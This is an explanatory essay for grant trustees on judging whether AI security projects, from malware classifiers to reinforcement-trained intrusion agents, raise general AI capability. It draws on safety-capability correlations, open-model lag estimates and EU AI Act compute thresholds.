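The line predicts an AUROC of 78% for a model with 75% accuracy. One team replaces that model with a larger one, which has 85% accuracy and an AUROC of 82%. The line predicts this too, so the team has only moved along it. Another team keeps the original model and improves the scoring formula. Accuracy stays at 75% and the AUROC rises to 85%, seven points above the line. A third team invents a better pretraining method, which gives 85% accuracy and an AUROC of 90%, eight points above the line.

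The new pretraining method produces the best detector and exceeds the trend line by the most, but it also raises accuracy by ten points. A project can therefore improve detection by more than the trend predicts and still advance general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, as the pretraining team has done, but they advise more cautious researchers to leave general capability almost unchanged. Trustees who want a capability-neutral project need that stricter standard, so they should look at how much the project raises general capability.

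### A single score for general capability

ImageNet accuracy is a crude stand-in for general capability, since it measures only how well a model sorts photographs. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a broader measure for language models in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the co-authors, so the study extends their earlier argument and is not an independent check of it.

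Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 tests, including academic knowledge, mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They expressed each score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average for that test. They then used principal component analysis, the method that found the normal pattern in the hospital computer's traffic, to choose the weights that make this sum vary most between models:

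capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single number accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest chat models in the study, scored 4.85. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 1.10, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored −7.56.

The next step was to rank the models by capability, rank them again by their results on a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders with the Spearman correlation. If no two models tie, the formula is:

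correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

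Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. The table shows some of the results for chat models, and a higher score means safer on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long documents | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
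| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less ruthlessly in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

The WMDP result means that more capable models have more knowledge that would help an attacker. Much of the same knowledge presumably helps defenders, so scores on a security quiz would probably rise with general capability too.

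Similar-sounding benchmarks can give opposite results. For example, two image benchmarks measure adversarial robustness. One uses natural photographs that models find difficult, and its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with ImageNet accuracy. The other uses images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the model, and its scores had a correlation of −0.42 with ImageNet accuracy.

The choice of formula matters as well. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better, and Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

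Brier score = average of (share correct − confidence)² + average of share correct × (1 − share correct)

A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. The first part of the Brier score is therefore zero for both. But the second part is 0.21 for the 70% model and about 0.05 for the 95% model, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Across language models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the first part. A funder who paid for better Brier scores could therefore be paying mostly for accuracy.

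These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 26 chat models. If the measured value is 0.4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, which makes it hard to tell low correlations from high ones. Ren and colleagues also left out anomaly detection because it lacked well-established benchmarks, and they did not test malware classifiers or protein screening tools.

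### Why a correlation does not measure contribution

A high correlation is evidence that progress on a benchmark depends on general capability, but not that work on the benchmark contributes to it.

Ren and colleagues included both mathematics and medical questions among their capability tests because models that are good at one are usually good at the other. But when Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, it got better at mathematics and worse at medical questions. The two scores rise together across models mostly because larger models with more training are better at nearly everything, so the correlation doesn't show how training a particular model on one subject affects the other.

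A score's correlation with general capability can overstate or understate a project's effect, because a team can raise a highly correlated score without improving any general model, and work on an uncorrelated task can still produce a general method.

To measure how much a tool contributes to general capability through its weights, researchers have to test the same model before and after the defensive training. Correlation studies can still help them choose the tests, such as those of academic knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics that Cisco and Ren et al. both used.

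### Questions that could replace the narrowness test

A trustee could learn more about contribution from five questions than from the narrowness of the tool:

1. What base model, if any, does the tool use, and did other general models help to make it?
2. Is the base model fixed and already public?
3. Does the adapted copy beat its base on general benchmarks?
4. Does the training teach the model to label, or to reason and act?
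5. Will the team publish general methods or data?

A tool shouldn't pass just because it has no base model, since the developers of the Hrrformer started from scratch and still produced a general method. The best objection to asking applicants about a base model is that the answer mainly shows whether the tool depends on one. But the answer also helps the trustees decide what to check next. They should examine every tool's methods and data, and if it was built on a general model, they should also compare it with that model.

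A fixed, public base is reassuring because everyone already has it, and the project doesn't send its data to a company that might use it to improve the next version. But the best models are usually not public, so requiring a public base could leave defenders with weaker tools. The trustees should also make "fixed" a condition of the grant, because custom alone may not be enough. Ren and colleagues note that anomaly-detection researchers commonly hold the model constant, but that similar customs have broken down elsewhere, as in work on damaged or blurry images, where researchers began with measures that controlled for general capability and gradually moved away from them.

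Comparing the copy with its base comes closest to measuring the effect directly, but the result depends heavily on how researchers run the tests and whether the base already answers in the right format. A careful team would therefore start with a model that already follows instructions and test both versions with the same software. It would also train a control copy on the same amount of ordinary chat. If the control improved just as much, the malware data would offer general developers no added benefit over ordinary chat.

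Such tests need not cost much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2, a large public model, costs $46. AISI averaged ten runs for each model, so testing a base model and its copy this way would cost about $920, plus the work of building the tests. General benchmarks should cost even less because they mostly involve shorter answers. However, even a perfect comparison covers only the weights, so it would miss a valuable training method that a project published while its own model got worse.

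The trustees can distinguish projects that look alike from outside by asking whether a model learns to label or to reason. But if they refused projects because the model learns to reason, they would reject some of the most useful defences. A classifier can't investigate an intrusion, and AISI reports that two commercial models released in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen. The trustees would do better to use the distinction to decide how much testing a project needs.

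Restricting publication would also stop other researchers from checking the tool and other defenders from using it. EMBER has been valuable mainly because Endgame released it. Few new methods turn out to help large general models, so a blanket ban would give up a sure benefit to avoid an unlikely harm. The trustees could let a team publish its labelled malware freely and ask for a separate discussion before it releases a new architecture or training method.

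All five questions give applicants a reason to describe their work favourably. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to funders. A benchmark comparison is much harder to fake than a description of the team's intentions, because an independent evaluator can rerun it.

### How far public models trail the frontier

The disadvantage of requiring a public base depends on how far such models trail the best commercial ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated this gap in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download). It then found the most recent date when the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months under a stricter rule that the open model's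 estimated score must be higher than the older model's.

Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones. Commercial laboratories also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

AISI measured cyber skills separately. It gave models 70 short security tasks and put them in simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It performed about as well on the short tasks as leading models four months older, and in the networks it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

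Later results don't show the gap closing much further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six- to seven-month gap in cyber skills, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. These estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether the gap has widened since July.

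This lag limits what a public base can contribute to the most advanced AI. In Epoch AI's analysis, the best open models trailed by an average of 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A security team that adapted the best open model would have to add roughly that much general capability to match what commercial laboratories already had. Small models are much further behind. Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, scored 119.5, compared with 158.2 for GPT-5.5. But a team that improved the best open model and released the result could still advance the general capability available to everyone.

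A lag of several months hardly matters for a screening classifier, but it matters more for a tool that has to investigate attacks, because the attackers may be using a better model. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before current attack skills become available without safeguards. Releasing a public model with much better cyber skills would shorten that time, even if the model were no better at anything else.

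### How European rules treat modified models

European regulators have had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have duties such as complying with copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which models and companies these duties cover.

Under the guidelines, the European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The law firm BCLP, in *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), equates this amount of compute with training a model of about one billion weights on a large amount of data.

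Ren and colleagues estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Roughly two of the six calculations run the model, and the other four determine how to change each weight. By this formula, a model with one billion weights would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

A model that meets both conditions may still not count as general-purpose. PYMNTS reports that models trained only for specific tasks, such as transcribing speech, are excluded even if they used as much compute as a general-purpose model. This exemption resembles the narrowness test. A malware classifier made of decision trees would fall outside the definition because it can't generate language. METAGENE-1, the wastewater model with 7 billion weights, can't generate language either, and its training would have taken only about 6.3 × 10²²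 FLOP even if each of its 1.5 trillion genetic letters counted as a separate token.

A company that modifies somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning a language model, becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* more strictly describes the one-third threshold as the exceptional case in which a modifier becomes a provider.

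According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced or influential ones, it becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule divides legal responsibility between companies, so it is a poor guide to what fine-tuning does to a model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that it applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model, it legally remains the same model, however much compute the work takes. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, a Commission spokesperson said that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". That is a sensible aim for a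 regulator, but it doesn't help a funder judge whether a small modification has made the model more capable.

### Three security projects compared

Suppose the trustees receive three applications. One team wants to train boosted trees on EMBER's features. Another wants to train an open language model with 8 billion weights on security documents, much as Cisco did. The third wants to use reinforcement learning to train an agent that investigates intrusions.

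For the language model, assume that the base was trained on 15 trillion tokens and that the team adds 5 billion:

original training = 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

added training = 6 × 8 billion × 5 billion = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The added training is about 0.03% of the original. Reaching the one-third threshold would take 5 trillion tokens of security text, roughly a thousand times what Cisco's researchers collected, so a project like theirs would be very unlikely to reach it.

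A small share of compute does not prove a small effect. Cisco's additional training was about this size, and it raised the model's accuracy at matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses by nine percentage points. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between compute and capability among base models, but they compared whole models with very different amounts of training, so their result doesn't show how much the last 0.03% of a model's training can change.

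The agent makes the problem clearer. For a like-for-like comparison, suppose it starts from the same base and makes 100,000 attempts at investigations, each involving 50,000 tokens. It must run the model once to produce each attempt, which adds about two calculations per weight for every token, and then train on the result:

agent training = 8 × 8 billion × 5 billion = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 0.04% of the original compute, almost the same share as for the model trained on security text. But the reinforcement learning experiments suggest the agent is more likely to improve at programming and planning.

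| | Boosted trees | Language model trained on security text | Agent trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | Public and fixed | Public or commercial |
| What the model learns to do | Label files | Predict security text | Plan and carry out investigations |
| Added compute, as a share of the base's | Not applicable | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Effect on general scores | Cannot take the tests | Academic knowledge fell by 2.4 points in Cisco's case | Unknown, and likely to matter |
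| By-product most useful to others | Labelled files | Filtered security text | Simulated networks with automatic scoring |

The boosted trees offer developers of general AI almost nothing, so the trustees could approve the grant after confirming that it doesn't also pay for a new architecture.

The language model needs a before-and-after test, but Cisco's results give good reason to expect its general scores to stay level or fall. The trustees should look again if the team decides to add chat training or long reasoning, because either could change the result.

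The agent needs the closest examination. A model with 8 billion weights might almost never complete a long investigation, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. The team would therefore have good reason to start from something like GLM-5.2, where an improvement in general skill would be more useful to other developers. The team would also have to build many simulated networks that score the agent automatically. Even if the team never released the agent, a general AI company could use those networks to train its own models to plan and recover from mistakes.

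The trustees could still fund the application, starting with a small pilot. They could test the agent and its base model on programming, planning and instruction-following, and keep the simulated networks private until they have the results. If the agent scores about the same as its base model, they could fund the rest with more confidence. If it scores higher, they will at least know roughly how much general capability they would be accepting in return for a better defence.
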